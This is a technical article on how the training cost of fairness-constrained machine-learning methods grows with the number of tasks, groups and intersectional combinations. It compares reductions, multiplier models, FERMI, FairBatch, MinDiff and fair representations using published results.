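$$\frac{4\rho^2B^2\ln(K+1)}{\nu^2}$$

K is the number of constraints, with each equality counted as two inequalities. B caps the sum of the multipliers, ν is the error allowed in the solution, and ρ is the largest amount by which any classifier can violate a constraint. Each round takes at least one training run, and checking whether to stop can take another.

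The bound grows slowly with K because K appears only inside a logarithm. For equal false positive rates on one task, going from 2 groups to 24 raises K from 4 to 48 and multiplies the bound by 2.4. Enforcing the constraints more precisely raises the bound faster. The remaining violation on the training data can be as large as (1 + 2ν)/B, so halving this maximum means doubling B, which quadruples the bound.

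The formula shows how the amount of training grows but is useless for predicting the actual amount. For equalized odds with two groups, B = 10 and ν = 0.1, it allows about 350,000 rounds. In *demo exponentiated gradient reduction sklearn.ipynb*, a worked example for the fairness toolkit AIF360, the loop trained the base model 29 times.

Agarwal and colleagues tested their method on logistic regression and boosted decision trees, using four datasets of 7,918 to 60,420 records and at most four groups. It generally matched or beat the alternatives, and 29 runs are practical for such models. A network that takes four hours to train would need 116 hours, or nearly five days. The method also handles only one yes-or-no decision at a time, so 100 separate classifiers would take 2,900 runs.

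A team could try to avoid that by training one shared network on all the tasks in every round, with all the constraints in the same loop. Going from one task and one group to 100 tasks and two groups would raise K from 2 to 400 and multiply the bound by about 5.5. Agarwal and colleagues don't test this. Their guarantee also assumes that each run finds the best possible classifier for the current costs, which nobody can ensure for a neural network.

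In *Unleashing Linear Optimizers for Group-Fair Learning and Optimization*, Alabi, Immorlica and Kalai (2018) prove that optimising for performance across a small number of groups, which may overlap, is "not significantly harder" than optimising average performance. But the theorem treats the number of groups as a constant, so it doesn't show that optimisation stays manageable as groups are added.

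### More than two classes

*A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (Boubekraoui, d'Aloisio and Di Marco, 2026) extends the loop to classifiers that choose among several classes. With two groups and C classes, equalized odds needs 4C² inequalities, because the rate of every prediction must match for every true class. Going from two classes to nine raises the number of inequalities from 16 to 324. The number of rounds needed for a given precision only about doubles, because the paper's convergence result again depends on the logarithm of the number of constraints.

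The method was also tested on seven datasets with more than two classes, again with two groups in each. At least one version gave a better combination of fairness and accuracy than plain logistic regression in 90.5% of the comparisons. Accuracy suffered most on the two datasets with the most classes. The version with the most constraints was also the fastest to train, at about 6 seconds compared with 10 for the others, so the number of constraints did not determine the training time.

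This extension doesn't cover the comment filter, where one comment can be both toxic and insulting. The forum could treat each combination of the three labels as a class, which gives eight classes, but ten yes-or-no tasks would give 1,024. Most of those classes would have too few examples from each group to measure anything.

### Adjusting multipliers during training

With a neural network, developers can avoid retraining by adjusting the weights and the multipliers in the same run. The objective is called a Lagrangian:

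$$L(\theta,\lambda)=g(\theta)+\sum_i \lambda_i h_i(\theta)$$

Here θ are the network's weights, g is the ordinary loss, and h_i is the amount by which the network breaks constraint i. Training moves the weights to lower L and the multipliers to raise it. A multiplier therefore grows while its constraint is broken. It shrinks while the constraint is satisfied with a margin, but never below zero.

This resembles the MinDiff loss with a separate strength for each pair of task and group, except that the strengths adjust automatically during training. A single run therefore replaces the search over combinations of strengths, although someone still has to choose how fast the multipliers change.

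Storing a multiplier takes almost no memory, but updating one requires examples from the right group with the right label. If the program updates every multiplier at every step and gives each constraint its own examples, the batch grows with T × G as before. If it draws one constraint at random at each step, the batch stays small, but each multiplier rarely changes. Penalising one random task-group pair in MinDiff has the same drawback.

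### A model that sets the multipliers

*Approximate Heavily-Constrained Learning with Lagrange Multiplier Models* (Narasimhan, Cotter and colleagues, 2020) proposes a way to apply what training learns about one constraint to the others. A second model learns to turn a list of features describing each constraint into that constraint's multiplier. For a group, the features could be the attributes that define it. If the main model treats older women unfairly, the second model can also raise the multiplier for older Black women before training has sampled that group.

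The saving comes at a price, which is easiest to see in the simplest version, where a set S of constraints shares one multiplier. That multiplier responds only to their average:

$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j\in S}h_j(\theta)\le 0$$

Suppose two groups share a multiplier, and each group's error rate may be at most 1 percentage point above the overall rate. If one group is 4 points above the overall rate and the other is 2 points below, the first is 3 points over its limit and the second is 3 points under. These average to zero, so the multiplier stops growing and the first group's error rate stays too high. Narasimhan and colleagues see an advantage in this, because training falls back on a sensible average when it can't satisfy every constraint. But averaging gives little protection to a group that is over its limit.

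A more flexible model can give the two groups different multipliers. This flexibility matters in the theory of Narasimhan and colleagues, which guarantees small violations only by a measure that the multiplier model can express. A guarantee for the worst-treated group would need a model that can single out any constraint. Narasimhan and colleagues think any practical model is unlikely to do this when there are extremely many constraints, and they say they can't guarantee that every constraint will hold.

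### The test with 535 groups

Narasimhan and colleagues' largest experiment on demographic groups used a linear classifier to predict which of 1,994 US communities have high crime rates. They defined overlapping groups by minimum percentages of Black, Hispanic and Asian residents and dropped those with less than 1% of the data, which left 535. Each group's error rate could exceed the overall rate by at most 1 percentage point. Every training step used one randomly drawn group.

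In the table, the violation is the number of percentage points by which the group at the 95th percentile exceeds its limit. A negative number means that at least 95% of the groups meet their limits.

| Multiplier model | Training error | Training violation | Test error | Test violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 11% | 5 | 15% | 9 |
| One shared multiplier | 14% | 3 | 17% | 11 |
| Linear | 14% | 3 | 15% | 14 |
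| One hidden layer | 14% | 2 | 16% | 10 |
| Two hidden layers | 21% | −2 | 23% | 7 |
| Three hidden layers | 20% | −2 | 21% | 5 |
| Search for the worst group at every step | 20% | −2 | 22% | 4 |

The most flexible multiplier model did nearly as well as exhaustively searching for the worst-treated group at every step. But its classifier misclassified 21% of new communities, compared with 15% without constraints. Always predicting low crime would misclassify only 30%.

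On the test data, all three simpler models had larger violations than the unconstrained classifier, though for two of them the difference is within the uncertainty. So the fallback worked on the training data but did not protect the worst-off groups in new data. The smallest groups contain only about 20 communities, too few to estimate an error rate to within a percentage point.

The best multiplier model doesn't save storage. With three inputs and three layers of 50 units, it has about 5,350 adjustable numbers, ten times as many as 535 separate multipliers. It may still help because one update affects many groups, but the comparison doesn't include 535 separate multipliers, so we can't tell how much.

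Two other experiments involve even more constraints. In one, the classifier had to give three racial groups in the Adult census data equal true positive rates, although only unreliable group labels were available for training. Narasimhan and colleagues imposed the constraints for every set of true group labels consistent with the unreliable ones, and the number of such sets can grow exponentially with the number of records. At the highest noise level, their classifier met the constraints on average and had an error of 18.9%, compared with about 22% for two methods designed for this problem. At two of the lower noise levels, one of those methods was more accurate.

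The other experiment ranked search results. For each query, the rate of ranking errors was allowed to differ by at most 25 percentage points between two groups of documents. On 100 new queries, the 90th-percentile gap exceeded this limit by 28 points without constraints, 25 points when training constrained only the average over queries, and 20 points with a multiplier model. So even with the multiplier model, one query in ten had a gap of about 45 points or more. Overall ranking error rose from 39.4% to 41.2%.

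Each of these experiments has only one task. With several tasks, a developer could describe each constraint by its task as well as its group, and each batch would need examples for only the sampled constraint. But the multiplier model doesn't help the classifier in the same way, because each step still corrects the classifier only for the constraint sampled at that step.

### A penalty that works with small batches

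FERMI, the method of Lowy and colleagues, keeps a fixed penalty strength but makes the penalty reliable on the ordinary batch. For predictions j and groups r, the penalty is

$$D=\sum_{j}\sum_{r}\frac{p(j,r)^2}{p(j)\,p(r)}-1$$

where p(j, r) is the share of examples that belong to group r and get prediction j. If two groups are equally large and the classifier flags 30% of one and 10% of the other, D is 0.0625. If it flags the same share of both, D is zero. For equal false positive rates, the shares cover only truly negative examples.

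Squaring a share estimated from a few examples gives too large a result on average, because chance errors in either direction enlarge the square. FERMI avoids this with an identity. For any number x,

$$x^2=\max_w\,(2wx-w^2)$$

For a fixed w, the expression in brackets contains x but not its square, so small batches estimate it correctly on average. Training changes the network to lower the loss and, at the same time, changes w to raise this expression. FERMI does the same with a table W that has one entry for each combination of group and prediction, which makes 48 entries for 24 groups and yes-or-no predictions. A system with 100 tasks could keep 100 such tables, or 4,800 entries.

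Lowy and colleagues prove that training converges to an approximate solution for any batch size, even a single example. The guarantee covers the combined loss at the chosen λ but not any particular gap between groups, so developers still have to tune λ. *f-FERM* (2023) extends the idea to a wider family of measures. If the bias is left uncorrected, it can stop training from converging even on simple problems, and *Dr. FERMI* warns that it can produce unfair models.

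FERMI's penalty is weaker than MMD in one respect. It calculates the shares from the model's probabilities, so for a yes-or-no prediction it depends only on each group's average score. Like the correlation penalty, it therefore misses differences between groups whose scores have the same average but different spreads. Lowy and colleagues suspect that their technique could produce a version of MinDiff that provably converges, but they don't develop one.

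### Changing the mix instead of adding examples

*FairBatch* (Roh, Lee and colleagues, 2020) leaves the loss and the batch size unchanged and alters only which examples fill each batch. Suppose a batch has 100 acceptable comments, 20 from a group and 80 from everyone else. If the model's loss is higher on the group's acceptable comments than on the others, the next pass over the data might use 22 and 78. After every pass, the program shifts the split by a fixed amount in whichever direction reduces the difference in loss. A developer can add this to existing PyTorch code by changing one line.

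Roh and colleagues report that their method is at least comparable to others in accuracy, fairness and running time on criminal-justice records, census data and photographs of faces. *Sample Selection for Fair and Robust Training* (2021) uses the same adjustment and also filters out examples with corrupted labels.

The approach limits differences between groups less tightly as the number of groups grows. Comparing every pair among 24 groups would take 276 comparisons, so Roh and colleagues compare only neighbours in a list, which takes 23. If each neighbouring pair may differ by 1 percentage point, the first and last groups may differ by as much as 23 points.

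To save computation, FairBatch also adjusts the sampling only for the largest difference. In a run of 25 passes, like those in Atwood and colleagues' comment experiment, it would make at most about 25 adjustments, so most pairs in a system with 200 pairs of task and group would never get one. Tasks would also interfere with each other, because sampling more of a group's comments to help the insult classifier changes the training data for every task in a shared network. Roh and colleagues prove convergence for a single comparison under conditions that simple models can meet, but offer no guarantee for neural networks.

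### A benchmark on census data

*Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks* (ICLR 2026) compares algorithms that train on small batches while enforcing constraints on how far the groups' average losses may differ. For more than two groups, the researchers compare each group with the average of all groups, so five groups need five constraints instead of the ten needed to compare every pair.

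They tested three types of algorithm:

- Augmented Lagrangian methods adjust multipliers during training and also penalise the square of each violation. One version, SSL-ALM, adds a term that keeps the weights from changing too abruptly.
- Switching Subgradient checks the constraints at each step. If they are broken by more than a set tolerance, it takes a step to repair them, and otherwise it takes a step to improve accuracy.
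- Stochastic Ghost solves a small optimisation problem at each step to find a direction that serves both aims, using batches of random size.

The first experiment used 17,917 census records from Oklahoma to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, with white and non-white people as the groups. The network had two hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, and each tuning run took 30 seconds on a laptop. The table gives averages over ten runs on test data. The last column shows how much true and false positive rates differ between the groups.

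| Method | Wrong predictions | Difference in error rates |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 20.9% | 0.155 |
| Fairness penalty | 21.1% | 0.141 |
| SSL-ALM | 22.3% | 0.108 |
| Augmented Lagrangian without smoothing | 24.4% | 0.114 |
| Stochastic Ghost | 23.9% | 0.123 |
| Switching Subgradient | 21.2% | 0.168 |

The researchers consider the two augmented Lagrangian methods the best compromise. The evidence is stronger for SSL-ALM, which cut the difference by almost a third while losing 1.4 percentage points of accuracy. The version without smoothing lost more accuracy, and on the test data the reliability of its predictions differed much more between the two groups than with ordinary training.

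In the second experiment, on records from Virginia with five groups defined by marital status, a well-tuned penalty did about as well as the constrained methods, but its results were sensitive to its strength. On the validation data, a strength of 0.3 gave a loss of 0.475 and a violation of 0.030. At 0.4, the loss was 0.512 and the violation 0.001, and at 0.5 the violation was gone but the loss was 0.550. SSL-ALM's advantage was easier tuning, since it removed the violation at all four settings tried, with a loss between 0.530 and 0.542.

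These algorithms don't by themselves remove the growth with the number of groups. In the two-group experiment, the researchers drew the same number of examples from each group to estimate the constraints. If that number stays fixed, each new group adds more examples. Their software can define up to 5.7 billion groups, but the experiments used two and five. The researchers also found no existing algorithm with a convergence guarantee for the general problem of training neural networks under such constraints.

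### Comparing the costs

The table compares the methods for one network that handles T tasks and G groups, with n examples in each MinDiff stream. For methods tested on only one task, it assumes that they extend to a shared network.

| Method | Extra examples per step | Training runs | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard MinDiff | 2nTG | One for each λ tried | None for small batches |
| MinDiff-IO | 2n | One for each λ tried | None for small batches |
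| Reductions | None | Dozens; the bound grows with the logarithm of TG | Nearly meets every constraint on the training data, if each run finds the best classifier |
| Multiplier model | Enough for one constraint | One for each setting tried | Only for combinations of constraints that the model can express |
| FERMI | None | One for each λ tried | Converges at any batch size, but to no particular gap |
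| FairBatch | None | One for each setting tried | For one comparison and simple models only |
| SSL-ALM | A fixed number for each group | One for each setting tried | None for neural networks |

Reductions offer the strongest guarantee but take the most training runs. If 29 runs are typical, standard MinDiff takes less time until its batch is 29 times the ordinary size. With TensorFlow's batch sizes, that happens at 56 pairs of task and group. For a system with 100 tasks, two groups and an ordinary run of four hours, reductions on a shared network would take 116 hours and standard MinDiff 404. MinDiff-IO would take about six hours, or less if the hardware has spare capacity. Reductions therefore suit models that train in seconds or minutes, while large networks are better served by methods that need only one run at a time.

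Training with FERMI or FairBatch would still take close to the original four hours, but only if the ordinary data include group labels. When those labels are scarce, most ordinary batches contain no acceptable comment known to belong to the group. FERMI's gradient would still be correct on average but very noisy, and FairBatch would have to repeat the same few comments. A team would then probably add a stream of labelled comments shared by all the tasks. With 64 of these comments per step, FERMI's batch would be 1.5 times the ordinary size, the same as MinDiff-IO's.

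## What happens when groups overlap and their combinations count?

A single comment can mention both Black people and women. An *intersectional group*, such as older Black women, combines several attributes. Atwood and colleagues left such groups out, which can hide unfair treatment, but including them makes the number of groups grow much faster than the number of attributes.

### Equal by race and by sex, unequal by both

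Suppose a filter handles 1,000 acceptable comments from each of four groups of authors. This invented table shows how many it wrongly hides.

| | Women | Men | Women and men together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black authors | 60 of 1,000 | 20 of 1,000 | 80 of 2,000 (4%) |
| White authors | 20 of 1,000 | 60 of 1,000 | 80 of 2,000 (4%) |
| All authors | 80 of 2,000 (4%) | 80 of 2,000 (4%) | 160 of 4,000 (4%) |

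Black women lose three times as many acceptable comments as Black men do, even though comparisons by race alone and by sex alone show no difference. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives an extreme example in which a classifier accepts every Black man and every white woman and rejects everyone else. The paper calls this problem *fairness gerrymandering*, and it can arise unintentionally.

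It also occurs with real data. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, trained linear classifiers on four datasets to equalise false positive rates for each attribute separately, then searched for combinations that the classifiers still treated unequally. On three of the datasets, these classifiers were much less fair to combinations than classifiers trained to be fair to them. On the fourth, which covers law students, the two kinds of classifier were almost equally fair to combinations. Having few protected attributes doesn't explain this exception, because the Adult census data has even fewer and showed a large difference.

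### How fast the number of combinations grows

With k yes-or-no attributes, there are 2ᵏ full combinations, or *cells*. A training cost that grows linearly with the number of groups therefore grows exponentially with the number of attributes. The table shows calculated figures for one task, using the batch sizes from TensorFlow's example and assuming 10,000 acceptable comments spread evenly over the cells.

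| | 2 attributes | 5 attributes | 10 attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | 4 | 32 | 1,024 |
| Growth factor, standard MinDiff | 3 | 17 | 513 |
| Growth factor, MinDiff-IO | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Average steps per penalty for each cell, MinDiff-IO | 4 | 32 | 1,024 |
| Acceptable comments per cell | 2,500 | 313 | 10 |

MinDiff-IO keeps the batch small, but with ten attributes it would hardly correct anything. A run of 25 passes at 76 steps each has 1,900 steps, so each cell would get about two penalties, and about 16% of cells would get none.

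A developer may also want to protect groups defined by only some of the attributes, such as Black women of any age. Each of the k attributes can then be yes, no or ignored, which gives 3ᵏ − 1 groups, excluding the one that contains everybody. For ten attributes, that is 59,048 groups.

Not every method becomes exponentially slower. For reductions, going from two attributes to ten raises the logarithmic bound on training runs only about 3.5 times. Each round still has to measure every group, but when the groups are full combinations of attributes, a single pass over the data counts the errors in all of them. A dataset of 10,000 comments can contain at most 10,000 of these combinations, however many are possible.

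### Too few examples in each cell

The problem in the last row of the table is harder to fix. If a filter wrongly flags 5% of the acceptable comments in a cell, there is a 60% chance that a sample of ten will contain no false positives. A single false positive would put the measured rate at 10%. Measuring the rate more precisely requires collecting and labelling more comments, so a faster computer doesn't help.

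*Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (2025) treats the shortage of data and the number of constraints as separate problems. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) concludes that these problems prevent developers from simply treating each combination as a new attribute and applying an ordinary method.

Standard research datasets already have this problem. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) divides 4,522 training records from Adult into 228 intersectional groups, with about 20 people in each, about five of them high earners. The researchers deliberately used only a tenth of Adult, but the groups are also small in a larger set of 15,000 Taiwanese credit records, where 285 groups average 53 people each, about 12 of them with a positive label.

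A fairness penalty computed on such groups can do harm because it also pushes the model to remove gaps that arose by chance. The paper calls this *fairness overfitting*. Its remedy, SAFER, calculates the strength of the evidence for each gap and mainly penalises the part that chance can't explain.

The clearest test used German credit data, with 500 training records and 32 groups. Almost none of the gaps in true positive rates could be distinguished from chance. SAFER left the model's loss at about 0.53 even with a strong penalty. Without the evidence threshold, the same penalty acted on this noise and raised the loss to about 0.69, the same as giving everyone a 50% chance.

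This protection has a drawback for small groups. If a filter treats a small group badly but the data contain too few examples to establish this, SAFER mostly leaves the gap uncorrected.

### Searching for the worst-treated group

Kearns and colleagues avoid listing the groups. They measure unfairness to a group g by multiplying its size by its gap, and require the result to stay below a limit γ:

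$$P(g=1,\,Y=0)\times\big|\mathrm{FPR}-\mathrm{FPR}(g)\big|\le\gamma$$

If the table of hidden comments covers all the data, Black women contribute a quarter of it and their rate is 2 percentage points above the overall rate, so the violation is 0.25 × 0.02 = 0.005.

Training then repeats three steps:

1. Train a classifier that minimises its errors plus a penalty for unfairness to the groups found so far.
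2. Search for the group with the largest violation, averaged over all the classifiers trained so far.
3. Add that group to the penalty.

As with reductions, the result is a mixture of classifiers.

To search the 2ᵏ groups without checking them one at a time, the program trains a second model on the truly acceptable comments. This model uses only the protected attributes to predict which of those comments the classifier flags. If the attributes help predict this, the model has found a group whose acceptable comments the classifier flags unusually often or unusually rarely.

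The saving in computation isn't guaranteed, however. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding an unfairly treated group is as hard as learning a classifier of the same type as the group definitions. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no fast method can find such a group in every dataset, even when the groups are as simple as "Black and female and over 60". They search with linear regression, which is fast but can miss a group, so a model that passes this check may still be unfair to some groups.

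In their 2018 experiments, the researchers checked whether the quick search was missing large violations. They limited the protected attributes to two, the shares of white and Black residents in a community, and measured 400 groups exhaustively while the quick search guided the training as usual. The largest violation fell from 0.028 to below 0.0028 within about 1,300 rounds, so the quick search did not miss anything important in this small case.

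### How many rounds the search takes

For one version of the method, Kearns and colleagues prove how many rounds are enough:

$$T=\frac{4\sqrt{n}\,\ln(2/\delta)}{\nu^4}$$

Here n is the number of records, δ is the probability of failure and ν is the error allowed in the solution. The formula does not include the number of groups, but for 1,994 records, δ = 0.05 and ν = 0.1, it gives about 6.6 million rounds, and each round takes many fits of the classifier.

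The researchers therefore ran a simpler version that trains one classifier and makes one search per round, but is guaranteed to converge only in the limit. They applied it to data on the same 1,994 US communities later used to test multiplier models, with 18 protected attributes. Most runs had roughly converged by 8,000 rounds. The trade-offs ranged from 12% error with a fairness violation of 0.025 to 21% error with no violation.

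In the follow-up, training on the law school data took thousands of rounds. On 2,021 records from Adult, training had not settled after about 180,000 rounds. Even so, the rounds produced many classifiers that balance accuracy and fairness differently, and a developer could choose among them. All these results describe the training data, so they don't show how fair the classifiers would be to new people.

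Thousands of rounds are practical only because each one requires fitting only a few linear regressions. With a network that takes four hours to train, 8,000 rounds would take more than three and a half years. The search removes the exponential growth with the number of attributes, but it would still be unusable in this form for large networks.

### Small groups get less protection

Because the violation is weighted by the group's size, the same limit can be strict for a large group and very loose for a small one. At γ = 0.005, a group whose acceptable comments make up 10% of the data is allowed a false positive rate up to 5 percentage points above the overall rate. If the group's acceptable comments make up only 1% of the data, the limit allows a gap of up to 50 points.

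Kearns and colleagues accept this because nobody can estimate error rates reliably for tiny groups. The weighting also lets them handle so many groups with limited data. The number of records needed to estimate the weighted violations of all 2ᵏ groups to a given precision grows only in proportion to k. Estimating each group's own rate to the same precision would require enough records in every cell.

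*Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* explicitly excludes small groups by training only on groups with enough data. This is statistically sound, since equal rates in a tiny sample are weak evidence about the population. But it leaves out the people in the smallest intersections, whom single-attribute comparisons already miss.

### From 2 groups and 4 classes to 8 groups and 16 classes

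*Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) directly tests what happens as the number of group combinations grows. Its framework, OptFair, has one method that corrects a model during training, by adjusting multipliers alongside the network's weights, and another that corrects it afterwards.

The experiment used three versions of the CelebA photograph task. The groups combine one, two or three of the attributes young, male and black-haired. The classes combine two, three or four of the attributes smiling, big nose, attractive and bags under the eyes. The goal was equalized odds, with no rate more than 0.05 from the average. The number of constraints in this table is groups × classes².

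| | 2 groups, 4 classes | 4 groups, 8 classes | 8 groups, 16 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraints | 32 | 256 | 2,048 |
| Accuracy, uncorrected | 75.8% | 63.5% | 56.3% |
| Accuracy, corrected in training | 75.2% | 58.5% | 48.9% |
| Accuracy, corrected afterwards | 75.2% | 60.9% | 46.4% |
| Bias, uncorrected | 0.146 | 0.437 | 0.714 |
| Bias, corrected in training | 0.059 | 0.091 | 0.348 |
| Bias, corrected afterwards | 0.056 | 0.083 | 0.260 |

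In the smallest version, correction during training nearly reached the target and lowered accuracy by half a percentage point. In the largest, it lowered accuracy by more than seven points and left a bias of 0.348, almost seven times the target. OptFair reduced bias in every version, and by about half even in the hardest one. Zhang and colleagues read this as evidence that it scales, though the model in the largest version was still far from fair by their own standard.

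The experiment changes the numbers of groups and classes together, so we can't tell how much of the decline comes from each. Going from 4 classes to 16 multiplies the constraints by 16, while going from 2 groups to 8 multiplies them by only 4. The decline might therefore be slower in a system with yes-or-no tasks.

Some of the remaining bias may also come from too little training. In the method's convergence guarantee, one part of the error scales with √(K/T), where K is the number of constraints and T is the number of rounds. Keeping that part constant with 64 times as many constraints takes 64 times as many rounds, although each round is a fixed number of gradient steps on the same network. The comparison reports accuracy and bias but not training times, so it doesn't show whether the larger versions took longer to train.

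### Penalising only the worst group

Another way to avoid a separate penalty for each group is to penalise only the group currently doing worst. *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification* (Kurian, Caquilpan Parra and colleagues, 2026) applies this to medical images. In each batch, the program finds the group whose sick patients get the lowest average scores and the group whose healthy patients get the highest. It then penalises overlap between those patients' scores and the scores of patients with the opposite diagnosis. Each diagnosis has two penalties, however many groups there are, and they use only the ordinary batch of 64 images.

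The researchers tested the method on 3,300 eye scans for glaucoma and on 82,282 chest X-rays covering three diagnoses. They calculated disparity from the ratios between the lowest and highest true and false positive rates, then averaged it over age, race and sex. A disparity of zero means equal rates.

| | Disparity, ordinary training | Disparity, worst-group penalty | Change in AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
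| Eye scans | 0.354 | 0.226 | −0.006 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.254 | 0.127 | −0.007 |

These were the best averages among six fairness methods, each run six times. On the eye scans, the lead over the next-best method, at 0.252, is within the uncertainty. Kurian and colleagues measured fairness and accuracy but did not report training times. Calculating two penalties on an existing batch should add little computation.

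The method doesn't yet handle combinations, because it defines each group by a single attribute value, such as women or patients over 60. Kurian and colleagues expect it to help intersectional groups, since a badly scored image may come from someone in several disadvantaged groups. However, they measured fairness only by age, race and sex separately. With eight equally common combinations and a diagnosis that a quarter of patients have, a batch of 64 would contain about two patients with the diagnosis per combination. The program would then often choose the "worst" group by chance.

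### One penalty for every combination

Monnier, George and colleagues (2026), in *MIFair*, use a single penalty that covers all combinations at once. It is the *mutual information* between the prediction and the full combination of attributes A, which measures how much knowing one tells us about the other. For equal false positive rates, the penalty is

$$I(A;\hat{Y}\mid Y=0)=\sum_a P(a\mid Y=0)\sum_{\hat y}P(\hat y\mid a,Y=0)\,\log\frac{P(\hat y\mid a,Y=0)}{P(\hat y\mid Y=0)}$$

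The mutual information for combined groups is zero only if every combination has the same false positive rate. In the table of hidden comments, it is zero for race alone and for sex alone, but about 0.005 for the two together. The factor P(a | Y = 0) again gives small groups less weight.

Monnier and colleagues tested the approach on Adult with eight groups (combinations of race, sex and relationship status, each with two values) and on CelebA with four, averaging results over five runs. They tried demographic parity, equal true positive rates and equal accuracy, but not equal false positive rates. On Adult, a strong enough penalty brought the difference in positive predictions between every pair of groups below 20 percentage points, a loose standard. Results were weaker for true positive rates, especially for non-white groups, because only a quarter of the records are positive.

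They also compared MIFair with an earlier penalty on 20 groups from Adult. The earlier penalty reduced the total gap between the groups' rates of positive predictions to 0.02, at 76.0% accuracy. MIFair's lowest reported gap was 0.19, at 78.8% accuracy. Neither result is impressive, since predicting a low income for everyone would be about 75% accurate and leave no gap.

Monnier and colleagues measured fairness and accuracy but not training time. Their penalty needs enough examples from every combination in each batch, so the computation reappears as larger batches. For Adult, they used all 33,916 training records as one batch, which is practical for a network with 16 hidden units but not for a large language model. The smallest group makes up about 2% of the data, so on average a batch of 128 would contain two or three of its members, and a batch would need about 1,600 records to contain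 32. Even if all combinations of k binary attributes were equally common, a batch with 32 examples of each would need 32 × 2ᵏ examples, which is 256 for three attributes and 32,768 for ten.

A penalty in *Fairness in Multi-Class Multi-Group Classification Problems via Contextual Coherent Risk Measures* (Dentcheva and Tian, 2026) has a similar limit. One version adds up the differences in loss between all pairs of groups, including intersectional ones, and weights each difference by the product of the two groups' shares of the data. If each group makes up 1% of the data, the weight is only 0.0001. Dentcheva and Tian say that their method scales well with the number of observations, but adding combinations is a different challenge because each one needs enough examples to estimate its loss.

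## Can one correction of a shared model serve many tasks?

Most of the methods above correct scores, and each task has its own scores. A network that handles many tasks also has layers shared by all of them. Correcting those layers could affect every task at once, including tasks not yet planned.

### Shared layers and heads

In a typical multi-task model, *shared layers* turn each input into a list of numbers, its *representation*. Each task has its own small output part, or *head*, that turns the representation into a prediction. *Is Fairness Truly Fair?* (Ding, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes hospital models that use shared layers to predict death, length of stay and sudden decline. In the comment filter, the shared layers would process each comment once, and three heads would produce the scores for toxicity, insult and identity attack.

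During training, each task's loss changes the shared layers and only that task's head. A penalty on the insult score therefore also changes the shared layers used to compute the toxicity score.

Sharing layers can make a task less fair even before anyone adds a fairness penalty. In *Understanding and Improving Fairness-Accuracy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021) trained models on two tasks separately and then together, and averaged the results over 100 runs. On the Adult census data, joint training slightly improved predictions of whether someone has capital gains, but the gap in false positive rates between men and women rose from 0.066 to 0.074. On the CelebA photographs, the gap grew by about 5% for the label "attractive" and shrank by about 5% for "smiling".

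### Removing group information

If the representations of two groups had the same distribution, no head could give the groups different average scores. Shen, Wong and Kankanhalli (2021), in *Fair Representation*, study what this achieves when the developer of the shared layers doesn't know which tasks will follow. They describe a representation by two numbers between 0 and 1:

- α is small if the representation reveals little about the group. The best possible classifier identifies the group with a balanced accuracy of at most ½ + α/2.
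- β is small if the representation is useful for the task. The best possible classifier predicts the task's label with a balanced accuracy of at least 1 − β/2.

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two classes, so guessing gives 50%. For seven measures of unfairness, including the FPR gap, Shen and colleagues prove that any head satisfies

$$\text{unfairness}\le C\cdot\max(\alpha,\beta)$$

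where C depends on the sizes of the groups and on how common positive labels are in each.

A small α isn't enough. Suppose half the comments in each population are abusive, and the representation is a single digit that is 1 for the baseline's abusive comments and the group's acceptable ones, and 0 for the rest. Half of each population gets a 1, so the digit doesn't reveal which population a comment comes from. But a head that flags every 1 hides all of the group's acceptable comments and none of the baseline's. This head is no more accurate than guessing, and Shen and colleagues argue that nobody is likely to use a representation for a task it can't predict.

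The two numbers can't both be zero if positive labels are more common in one group. With r as one group's share of the population and d as the difference in positive rates, their result simplifies to

$$\beta\ge\frac{r(1-r)\,d\,(d-\alpha)}{P(Y=1)\,P(Y=0)}$$

In the Adult data, 31.6% of men and 12.1% of women are high earners. If women make up a third of the records, removing all information about gender (α = 0) rules out only balanced accuracies above about 98%.

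The measured loss of accuracy was much larger. Shen and colleagues trained a network to compress and reconstruct the Adult records, with an MMD penalty on the difference between men's and women's representations, then trained a separate classifier to predict income. Compared with training without the penalty, balanced accuracy for income fell from 81.1% to 68.1% and the FPR gap from 0.108 to 0.010. The measured gap was far below 0.526, the theoretical upper bound for this representation.

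Their test on faces is closer to the situation of a team with many tasks. They trained shared layers to recognise people in 3.1 million photographs, again with a penalty on gender differences. They then trained classifiers for facial attributes on CelebA without a fairness penalty. These are five of the ten attributes the classifiers predicted best.

| Attribute | Balanced accuracy, uncorrected | Balanced accuracy, corrected | FPR gap, uncorrected | FPR gap, corrected |
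|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey hair | 92.5% | 92.6% | 0.072 | 0.017 |
| Eyeglasses | 91.6% | 94.0% | 0.051 | 0.017 |
| Blond hair | 91.8% | 91.2% | 0.136 | 0.021 |
| Five o'clock shadow | 88.3% | 86.7% | 0.482 | 0.166 |
| Wearing lipstick | 89.9% | 78.8% | 0.744 | 0.286 |

One correction made all five tasks fairer and hardly changed accuracy on any of them except lipstick, which is closely tied to gender. Accuracy fell more on the original task, which was to identify the person in a photograph from a large set of candidates. The uncorrected network ranked the right person first 49.9% of the time, and the corrected one 34.3%. A strong classifier could still infer gender from the corrected representation about three times in four.

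Adding tasks does not increase the training work this approach requires, because the penalty applies to the representation rather than to any score. The work does grow with the number of groups, since each group needs its own comparison, unless training alternates between groups as MinDiff-IO does. The teams that build the heads don't need group labels, which would help where different teams own the classifiers.

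### What no representation can guarantee

Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021), in *Impossibility results for fair representations*, prove a limit on such guarantees for two different tasks on the same population. Unless positive labels are equally common in both groups for each task, no representation can allow perfect predictions on both tasks and also force every possible head to satisfy equalized odds on both.

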